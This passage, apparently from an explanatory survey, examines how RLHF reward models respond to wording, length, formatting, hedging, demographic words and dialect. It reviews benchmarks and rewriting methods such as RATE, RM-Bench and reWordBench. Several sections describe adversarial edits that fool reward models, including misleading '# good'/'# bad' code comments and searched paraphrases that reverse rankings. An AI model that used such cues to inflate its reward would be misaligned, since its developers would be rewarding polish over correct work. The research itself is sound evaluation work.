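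People also differed in how much they liked longer answers. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But those people were hard to identify, because the typical participant had only six conversations.

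Personal information about raters improved predictions only slightly. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. The most helpful personal information raised this accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and that gain may be partly luck because it was the largest of 12 comparisons. A better model of the whole group, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

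The PRISM ratings date from late 2023. The system capped the length of answers, and 12.9% of them stopped mid-sentence. People may value extra length less in today's much longer answers.

### When a reward model copies its raters

Decades before RLHF, lens-model researchers built statistical models of judges and found that the models were often more accurate than the judges. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth. Replacing each person with a model of that person's own weights would raise it to an estimated 0.64, because the model applies those weights the same way every time, unlike the person. But if a judge gives too much weight to confidence, the model will too.

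A reward model is far more complicated than a weighted sum of cues, but it could inherit its raters' preferences in the same way. If it does, some of its apparent bias towards surface features may accurately reflect the raters' own bias.

A reward model that accurately reproduces its raters' preferences can look more biased than they are. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers. A Bradley–Terry model that learns this perfectly will score the longer answer about 0.4 higher, because σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. If the same is true of every such pair, the longer answer will always score higher. An audit that counts only which answer scored higher would find that the reward model favors the longer answer 100% of the time and its raters only 60%.

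This may partly explain why, in Planorama, simple surface features accounted for much more of the models' preferences than of people's. It's probably not the full explanation, since the models also favored trivia plans with more steps, while people favored plans with fewer.

A better test is to compare the score gap with how raters voted on the same pair. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of the longer answer and the gap is 0.4, the model has reproduced their preference. If the gap is 2, the model predicts that 88% of raters would choose the longer answer, so it has exaggerated their preference. More labels from the same raters could help correct the exaggeration, but if the model already matches their votes, more labels would only make the match more exact.

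## How can a test separate wording from substance?

Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, but this doesn't prove that they reward length, because longer answers may also say more. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers one point and incorrect answers zero, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers in a dataset are correct but only 40% of the short ones are, the long answers will score 0.4 points higher on average. Someone who saw only the averages could mistake this difference for a length bias.

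In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this comparison of averages the naive method and point out that more data doesn't help. With a million answers, the gap would still be 0.4.

### When is a feature spurious?

A test also needs a rule for which features shouldn't matter. For Lamparth and colleagues, a feature φ is spurious if

E[R | x, all the other features] does not depend on φ

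Here x is the question, R is the true quality of the answer, and E is an average over the answers in the test set. The feature φ is spurious if, among answers to one question that match on every other listed feature, the average quality is the same for every value of φ.

For the Everest question, suppose the listed features are correctness, the amount of physics explained and word count. Among answers that say 70 °C and explain the same physics, those with 200 words may be no better than those with 80, in which case word count is spurious. But if the amount of physics weren't listed, the longer answers would probably be better on average, and word count would count as relevant. Whether a feature is classed as spurious therefore depends on which features are listed and which answers are in the test set.

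Length usually reflects both wording and substance. Lamparth and colleagues note that it can contribute to quality directly, by making an answer more comprehensive, but that it also correlates with hedging and flattery. Their definition therefore usually counts length as relevant, even if much of the extra length is padding.

The features must also be able to vary separately. A writer can produce long and short answers with the same number of exclamation marks, but a five-word answer could hardly contain thirty of them. If the other features completely determined the number of exclamation marks, no two answers could differ in that number alone, and it would count as spurious under the definition by default.

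Nobody can observe R directly, so tests of a reward model use the model's score instead. If the score changes with a feature that doesn't affect quality, the model is biased.

### Counterfactual pairs

Ordinary datasets rarely contain two answers that differ in only one feature, so researchers create them:

1. They take a question and an existing answer.
2. They tell a language model to change one feature of the answer, such as its length, and nothing else.
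3. They score both versions with the reward model and subtract one score from the other.
4. They repeat this for many answers and average the differences.

The result is an estimate of the average treatment effect, a term from medical trials:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

In this formula, R is the reward model's score, y(1) is the answer with the feature, and y(0) is the same answer without it.

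*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests features in both directions. It adds a feature to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. A language model proposes the features, because a fixed list can be too coarse. When GPT-4o proposed features to explain one reward model's scores, only about 36% passed, so a plausible explanation of a score still needs to be tested.

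Step 2 is the weak point because the rewriting model often changes more than it should. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite each answer twice and discard the original. They tested this on film reviews with a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

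| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

The two rewrites get the same score, and neither has typos. If we compared the original with the first rewrite instead, starting with a vowel would seem to lower the score by two points, but the first rewrite also corrected the typos.

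The method is called RATE, for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. The difference for each answer is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the feature
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

The average over all answers is the estimated effect. Researchers can also average separately over answers that originally had the feature and answers that lacked it, since adding the feature may have a larger or smaller effect than removing it.

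As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the estimated penalty for vowels grew under both the naive method and the single rewrite but stayed near zero under RATE.

RATE provably gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature.

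The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model tends to add information when it lengthens an answer and remove some when it shortens one. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, an answer listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. The longer rewrite began to explain the range of sizes. The second rewrite, which was supposed to be short again, still said that small drives were ideal for compact devices. The original scored 0.134, the longer rewrite 0.174 and the second rewrite 0.163. Length seems to add 0.040 if we compare the first two scores, but only about 0.01 if we compare the last two. Most of the gain remained after the answer was shortened, so it may have come from the added explanation or the tidier layout.

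Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to build pairs for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, they gave an instruction to make the response longer "but change *nothing* else", which is hard to follow literally. In their sample pair, the short answer says that regular exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Much of this is padding, but it does tell the reader how much to exercise. The vagueness pairs differ in substance by design, because only one version makes specific claims.

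No independent standard exists for a good rewrite. Reber and colleagues judged theirs by reading them, and say this wasn't too difficult.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize the results with two rates. Let Δs be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. For N pairs,

skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δs > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |1[Δs > 0] − 1[most people prefer the version with more of the feature]|

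The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Skew is therefore the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which its ranking differs from the human majority's.

If the aim is to reproduce what raters prefer, a reward model's skew should match the human rate, not 50%. A skew of 50% would be right if the feature made answers better as often as worse, but it often doesn't. Reward models in the study favored the version with more list-like structure in 89.5% of pairs, but people favored it about as often, so the high skew doesn't show a serious bias. For length, the models' skew was only 60.1%, but people favored the longer version in just 33.7% of pairs, so even a model with a skew of 50% would have favored longer answers too often.

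Skew alone can hide disagreements. Suppose people prefer the longer version in the first five of ten pairs and the model prefers it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so the miscalibration is 100%.

Miscalibration can also make a faithful model look bad, because the measure doesn't account for how close the vote was. The reward model in the earlier example exactly reproduces its raters' 60% preference for longer answers. It always scores the longer version higher, but a majority of three raters would prefer that version only about 65% of the time, so the model's miscalibration would be about 35%. Comparing score gaps with vote shares would avoid this problem, but three votes per pair are too few to estimate a vote share well.

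The human figures are also imprecise. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. After they dropped ties and split votes, 89 length pairs remained, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 44%. They report 71.9% agreement on these pairs, but their formula counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so the lowest possible figure is 66.7%. Raters were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs. The gap between people and models on length is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

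### Invariance and sensitivity

A reward model should keep its score when only the wording changes (invariance) and change it when the substance changes (sensitivity). A model can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other. A model that gives every answer a score of 5 is perfectly invariant, but it scores 100 °C and 70 °C the same even when only one is correct. A model that gives one point for being right and ten for being polished passes a sensitivity test that compares equally polished answers, but it would still prefer a polished wrong answer to an unpolished right one.

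*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of pair as training data. For sensitivity, a language model identifies what makes an answer good, such as factuality, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in that respect. The reward model has to rank the two versions correctly. For invariance, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model has to score them as a tie. Nobody has to list the surface features in advance. However, a model that ignores polish in irrelevant answers might still reward it in relevant ones.

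Research on image recognition shows that the two properties can conflict. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that neural networks were too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then examined a model that recognized handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, the model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer under any change below a certain size. But some changes below that size made people see a different digit, so the model's answer should have changed too. Its answers matched people's on only 60% of the images altered this way by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

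Tramèr and colleagues also prove that it is as hard to build a distance measure that always puts images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits as it is to build a perfect classifier. Automatic checks on rewritten text have a similar problem. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on shortcuts, accepts a rewrite only if at least 55% of its tokens (words or parts of words) overlap with the original. For maths and code, the rewrite must also keep every number. An Everest answer that changed 70 °C to 100 °C could easily pass the overlap check, and the number rule might not catch the change if it applies only to maths and code.

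### Crossing style with correctness

A better test varies both wording and substance. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives right and wrong answers to each question in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. For factual questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write the right answers, then induced it to insert errors, and people checked the results. Many earlier benchmarks had used a strong model for the good answers and a weak one for the bad, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the strong model's style.

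Each right answer competes with each wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per question:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it scores the right answer higher. In normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In easy ones, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in hard ones, the wrong answer does. Guessing at random would give 50% accuracy, while giving every answer the same score would give 0%, because a tie counts as a failure.

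In one example, a correct answer about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

Changing the style also changes some of the content, because Liu and colleagues made the concise answers by summarizing the detailed ones. For chat questions, the right answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed style. A model that fails a hard comparison may be scoring the longer answer higher for its extra information, most of which could be correct. Even the normal comparisons differ in length, since the detailed wrong answers to chat questions average 406 tokens, longer than the right ones.

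A smaller version with two styles makes the arithmetic easier to see. These scores for the Everest question are invented:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Right (70 °C)** | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| **Wrong (100 °C)** | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Polish adds 1.1 points to the right answer and 1.5 to the wrong one, an average of 1.3. Correctness adds 1.1 points to a plain answer and 0.7 to a polished one, an average of 0.9. The reward model scores the right answer higher whenever the styles match, but it scores the plain right answer 0.4 points below the polished wrong one. That gap equals the difference between the two averages (1.3 − 0.9), as it does in any two-by-two table, so the plain right answer wins only if correctness adds more on average than polish.

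The example also shows what can go wrong with RATE's second assumption. Suppose the rewriter polishes every answer it rewrites. If researchers used it to measure the effect of correctness on plain answers, both rewrites would be polished, and the measured effect would be 0.7 instead of 1.1.

Training on these scores can make the policy more accurate even though the reward model gets the hard comparison wrong. If the starting model produced all four answers equally often and the penalty strength β were 1, the ideal trained policy would be right 69% of the time and polished 77% of the time, both up from 50%.

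## Does the score change when only the phrasing changes?

The most direct test is to reword an answer and see whether the reward model still ranks it the same way. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *reWordBench*. They took RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher, and edited its questions and answers in 28 ways. They then tested ten of the leading reward models of late 2024, including seven that output a score and three generative models that name the better answer.

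Wu and colleagues mainly measured rankings, because most edits change an answer's quality at least slightly. Putting quotation marks around an answer, for example, makes it look worse without changing its content, so a slightly lower score would be reasonable. But if two answers both get quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

The edits fall into three groups. Controlled edits use fixed templates, such as extra spaces around punctuation. Naturalistic edits imitate changes that happen to text in practice, such as typos, speech recognition errors and paraphrases by a language model. Targeted edits apply only to maths, Python code or safety questions.

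### Harmless rewording and misleading cues

One question asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The worse answer names three:

| Edit | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Dolphin and shark." | "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." |
| Paraphrase | "Shark and dolphin." | "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures…" |
| Typos | "Dolphin anw shark." | "Common pcean animals include syarks…" |

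Some of the targeted edits are misleading. In a Python example, the better program keeps only the whole numbers in a list, while the worse one returns the list unchanged. Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. Python ignores comments, so both programs run as before.

The table shows how accuracy changed across the ten models, from the largest fall to the smallest fall or largest gain.

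| Edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | −2 to −1 |
| Typos in 30% of words | −17 to +6 |
| Paraphrase | about −16 to −8 |
| Swapped answer formats (maths) | −23 to +1 |
| "# bad" on both programs | −20 to +22 |
| "# bad" on the better program, "# good" on the worse one | −86 to −35 |

Paraphrasing made a difference, but extra spaces made almost none. The drop in accuracy understates how often rankings changed, because some pairs go from wrong to right. If 12 pairs in 100 become wrong and 2 become right, accuracy falls by only 10 points even though 14 rankings changed.

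Some of the fall after paraphrasing may come from the paraphrases rather than the reward model. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. When one language model rewrites both answers, it may also remove real differences in clarity between them.

The maths edit exposed a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could score 100% from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B's barely changed. The Skywork model still scored the correct solution higher in most pairs after the swap, so format influenced its scores less than something closer to correctness did.

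The comments had a much stronger effect, lowering one model's accuracy on code from 96% to 10%. When both programs had "# bad" on their lines, accuracy changed by at most 7 points for eight of the ten models, so the comments mattered mainly when they favored one program over the other.

Accuracy fell about as much for larger models and generative models as for the rest. The reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench lost first place on 18 of the 28 edits. Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases makes a reward model's scores more stable.

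### When the prompt asks for a style

Wording is sometimes part of what makes an answer good, as when somebody asks for a definition in formal language. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adapt to such requests and whether they rank answers the same way when a request is reworded.

Their benchmark has 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four requests, each designed to make a different answer the best one, and two paraphrases of every request. One task is to define armed robbery. A terse, formal definition suits a request from someone preparing legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits one from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

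Suppose a reward model ignored the request and always ranked the four answers in the same order. Each answer is best for one of the four requests, so this model would pick the right answer 25% of the time and get half of the head-to-head comparisons right. It would also be perfectly consistent. The table compares it with some of the 24 models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested.

| Model | Right in head-to-head comparisons | Right answer first out of four | Same full ranking for all three wordings |
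|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking (hypothetical) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Two models trained by direct preference optimization | 54–55% | 30–31% | 56–59% |

The first two real models clearly use the request, but they put the wrong answer first about half the time. The two models in the last row are about as consistent as the Skywork model, but they aren't much better than a fixed ranking at picking the right answer.

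The consistency measure counts a failure even when a paraphrase only makes the third and fourth answers trade places, so the Skywork model may have kept the same favorite in many of the 42% of cases counted as failures. Qwen3-235B also saw the answers in random order, which may explain some of its inconsistency. Language models largely decided which answer suited which request, although Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks themselves, and people might disagree with some of those decisions.

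### Searching for a paraphrase that reverses the ranking

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied deliberately chosen paraphrases. The researchers measured which words in an answer most influenced the score and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the reward model preferred the worse answer.

In one example, a person says they feel much better when they drink a lot of alcohol. The better reply suggests deep breathing instead, while the worse one is glad the person enjoys drinking. The version of the better reply that lost begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". Its advice is the same, but its tone is breezier, and some human raters might have thought less of it too.

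The researchers then looked for the cause inside the reward models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier to tell the reversed pairs from the originals. On a set of comparisons about harmlessness, it was right 51% to 56% of the time with the raw activity and 92% to 95% with the features. The researchers conclude that reward models rely too much on "unstable features", which predict preferences well in ordinary data but change easily with the wording.

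The classifier's success is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because GPT-4o had edited all of the reversed pairs and none of the originals. The classifier may have just learned to recognize GPT-4o's edits.

Suppressing the features is a better test of whether they caused the reversals. When the researchers suppressed those that had become more active after the edits, the models returned to the right preference in 26% to 44% of the reversed pairs. But the models also switched to the wrong preference in 8% to 23% of the original pairs. Because the search stopped as soon as the preference flipped, many of the reversed pairs probably had nearly equal scores, and almost any disturbance would have flipped some of them back. The features probably play some part, but most of the reversals remain unexplained.

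### Removing or replacing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, examined how much the question affects the scores reward models give to maths solutions. These models learn from labels of correct and incorrect work instead of people's preferences.

A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Xu and colleagues then removed part of the reward model's input, or paired the solutions with the wrong question, and checked how often its pick was correct. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

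| What the reward model saw | Llama-based reward model, choosing from 8 | Skywork 7B, choosing from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 67.4% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 67.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 64.5% |
| Wrong question and full solution | 24.0% | 64.7% |

The Llama-based model raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 points without it. With the wrong question, it did no better than no selection. For the Skywork model, cutting the second half of the solution reduced accuracy about as much as changing the question, but the gain was much smaller to begin with, since the model's best result was only 3 points above no selection.

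A missing question does less harm than a wrong one because a solution usually reveals much about its question. A reader of "about 70 °C, because air pressure on the summit of Everest is a third of its value at sea level" can guess the question. If we put that answer under a question about boiling water at sea level, it becomes wrong.

A reward model that ignored the question would do equally well with the right question, the wrong one or none. The Llama-based model clearly used the question, since its choices depended on whether the question and solution matched. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check for consistency and don't truly understand the problem. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. When the question is wrong, all the solutions are wrong too, so even a perfect judge would have no good reason to choose one over another. A perfect judge could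 still spot arithmetic mistakes if there were no question at all.

A more revealing test would give the reward model a flawless solution to a slightly different problem. Xu and colleagues came close by replacing the numbers in the question with random ones. With a smaller Skywork model, this changed the scores more than removing or replacing the whole question did, especially for grade-school problems. A good judge's scores should change too, because the solution no longer answers the question. But a reward model could detect the mismatch just by comparing the numbers, without working out what the problem requires.

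Reward models trained on preferences also react when an answer doesn't match its prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) tested this by replacing prompts with random ones, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model that did best in Zhou and Li's head-to-head comparisons. Answers scored an average of 3.16 points higher with their own prompts than with random ones. That margin fell to 0.51 when the researchers left out a formatting marker that normally comes at the end of the text. Users never see this marker, and it doesn't affect whether an answer fits its question.

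### Changing one demographic word in the prompt

A prompt can also contain details that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They focused on requests where race and gender shouldn't matter, such as cooking instructions.

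A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept only answers with no words, such as "she" or "black", that would need to change for the other prompt. They scored each one under both prompts, again with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The answer was identical each time, so any difference in score came from the prompt.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain under the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
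| Gain for answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Gain for answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The average gain cancels out in training because it is a constant added to all the scores for one prompt, even though it looks like a bias towards white people and men.

A difference remains between the last two rows. Answers gained more under the white prompt if the language model had written them for that prompt, and likewise for the male prompt. Demir and colleagues treat half of this difference, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, as a bonus that an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. The answers contain no demographic words, so the reward model must be responding to other differences between them, perhaps in content or tone.

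The bonus is small. If two answers, one written for the male prompt and one for the female prompt, would otherwise tie, a gap of 0.15 in favor of the matching answer means the model predicts that about 54% of raters would choose it. Changing the word in the prompt would reverse the gap. But training can magnify small, consistent differences, and Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training increased the differences between answers to the two versions of a prompt. They measured the bonus in only one reward model, so it may be larger or smaller in others.

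### Are these ordinary robustness failures?

Wu and colleagues point out that small edits also cause errors in translation software, sentiment classifiers and many other language systems. Perhaps reward models are just fragile in the same way, and we can't tell from their mistakes whether they track what raters meant.

One of Wu and colleagues' edits replaces letters with almost identical characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". People can't see the difference, but a reward model receives different symbols. After this edit, one model's accuracy fell from 90% to 51%, about what it would get by guessing. It seems to have lost the information it needed, so we learn little from the drop about the kind of answer it rewards.

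Fragility doesn't explain an accuracy of 10%, though, because a model scoring at random should be right about half the time. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten must be following a misleading cue. In the Python test, its scores followed what the comments said about the code rather than what the code does. This isn't quite a preference for surface over meaning, because following the comments requires distinguishing the meanings of "good" and "bad".

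Reward models' scores also vary with dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English, and often scored the African American Language texts lower. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), however, words and parts of words found only in the dialect versions scored higher on average than those found only in the standard versions. Every reward model in that study also scored one dialect higher for some kinds of task and the other higher for the rest. A fixed penalty on dialect words wouldn't produce this pattern, so the effect of a phrase seems to depend on what surrounds it.

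Paraphrasing is the hardest case to judge. Some of the 8 to 16 points that reward models lost may come from fragility, and some from a preference for the original wording. People would probably change their minds about some of the reworded pairs too, especially the close ones. If raters' agreement with the original labels fell by 10 points after the same edits, a reward model that lost 10 points would be no more sensitive to phrasing than the raters were.

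## Do length, confidence and agreement earn reward apart from correctness?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested their reward model on summaries that someone had improved by shortening. The model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies that were rewarded only for reaching a target length. With language models as judges, these policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on a learned reward model did. The length-only policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the others.

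Length, confidence and agreement can all accompany a good answer, so some reward for them may be justified. The harder questions are whether these traits can outweigh correctness and whether reward models favor them more than raters do.

### Five features, judged by models and people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten pairs to compare four reward models with the majority vote of three human raters. They used 100 pairs to vary each of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and echoing their language) and vagueness.

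The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of a chatbot. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were mostly about research on language processing. The table shows how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature. The last column is calculated from the agreement rates in the paper and leaves out ties and three-way splits.

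| Feature | Reward models | People | Raters unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | 22% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | 57% |

Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The average correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. Some of the difference in size is expected, because a reward model makes the same choice every time, while the majority of three raters depends partly on chance, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The difference in sign is harder to explain this way, because chance doesn't tend to turn a preference for a feature into a preference against it.

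Close votes also inflate the disagreement rate. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The actual raters were unanimous even less often on sycophancy and length, although votes for "tie" may account for some of the splits. We can therefore learn little about the models from their 40.6% disagreement rate on sycophancy.

People chose the version with jargon in about 19 of 91 pairs, so the true rate is probably between 14% and 30%, well below the models' 47.5%. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, while picking jargon just as often but at random would have led to disagreement on about 49%. The models' choices therefore seem to have contained no useful information about which version people would prefer.

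The models' preferences also differed from people's on more than half of the vagueness pairs, where the raters were most consistent. But these raters were three of the paper's authors, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They presumably expected people to dislike vague answers.

Models and people clearly agreed on only one feature, structure, where they disagreed on just 12.6% of pairs. Most of this agreement comes from a shared preference for lists. Two judges who each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, regardless of the particular answer, would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

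To see where the models' preferences might have come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset used to train all four. When only one answer was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The jargon figure is far above the 20.9% for the rewritten pairs. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms is more likely to come from a writer or model with knowledge of the subject, and readers may choose it for its expertise despite the jargon. When the rewriting adds only jargon, readers no longer have that reason to choose the answer. The reward models chose jargon about half the time, close to the rate in their training data, so they may have learned the association correctly and then applied it where it no longer held.

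### Length in newer reward models

The four models above date from 2024. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, three from the Skywork V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for long answers. The paper also tested an older model, which the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

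The researchers had a language model write many solutions to each of a set of grade-school maths problems, then picked one right and one wrong solution per problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote each right solution to be at least two or three times longer without changing the answer, which raised their average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one.

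| Reward model | Right solution at normal length | Right solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not tell right solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long. It did much better when the right one was padded, but only because it favored longer text. Padding the right solution made all four newer models more likely to prefer a wrong one of normal length, and the Ai2 model lost 25 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove the length bias can create a bias toward shorter text.

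Some of the drop may be deserved, because the language model that wrote the padding was fairly small and may have introduced mistakes or made the solution harder to follow. People also preferred the shorter version in about two-thirds of Bharadwaj and colleagues' length pairs, so human raters can dislike padding too. A reward model's dislike of padding is clearly a fault when it is strong enough to make a wrong solution score higher than a correct one.

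The newer models don't favor short answers in general. Fein and colleagues also had a language model write 64 answers to each question and measured the correlation between score and length within each set. For the four newer models, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to +0.13 on everyday requests and from −0.02 to +0.03 on maths problems. For the DeBERTa model, it was +0.17 on everyday requests and +0.30 on maths problems. The reversal therefore appears when someone deliberately pads an answer, but hardly at all in the ordinary variation among answers a policy would produce.

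A benchmark can also make a bias look smaller than it is. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer was longer. The reward model FsfairX picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was longer and 77.9% of the time when it was shorter. For INF, a much larger 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 96.7% and 95.7%, which suggests almost no length bias.

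But INF did much worse on RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately. It chose the right answer in 92.8% of comparisons when that answer had the more elaborate style, 79.7% when the styles matched and only 52.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. RM-Bench's wrong answers contain subtle errors, while many of RewardBench's may be bad enough to lose regardless of length. A preference for elaborate answers matters most when errors are hard to spot.

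Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which someone asks why leaves change color in autumn. One answer correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other begins with "Sure!", uses bold text and several paragraphs, and says that scientists have discovered an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red and purple. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that 50.4% of raters would choose the false answer. That is practically a tie, but the invented hormone should have lowered the false answer's score far more than the format could raise it.

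Whether length is a fair sign of quality depends on the task. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a summary has to balance coverage against concision, and that either a shorter or a longer one may be better. Their trained policy wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones it was compared with. After the researchers controlled for length, the rate at which raters preferred the policy's summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%.

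Instructions can also change how raters treat length. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers told raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and to decide which summary had used its budget better. The paper reports that length then had no significant effect on rated quality. Raters no longer had to decide for themselves how much a longer summary should gain for covering more.

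### Hedging and stated confidence

To test the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They kept each question and answer the same but stated the answer either directly ("The answer is…") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…").

They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

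right ≥ right with a hedge ≥ wrong with a hedge ≥ wrong

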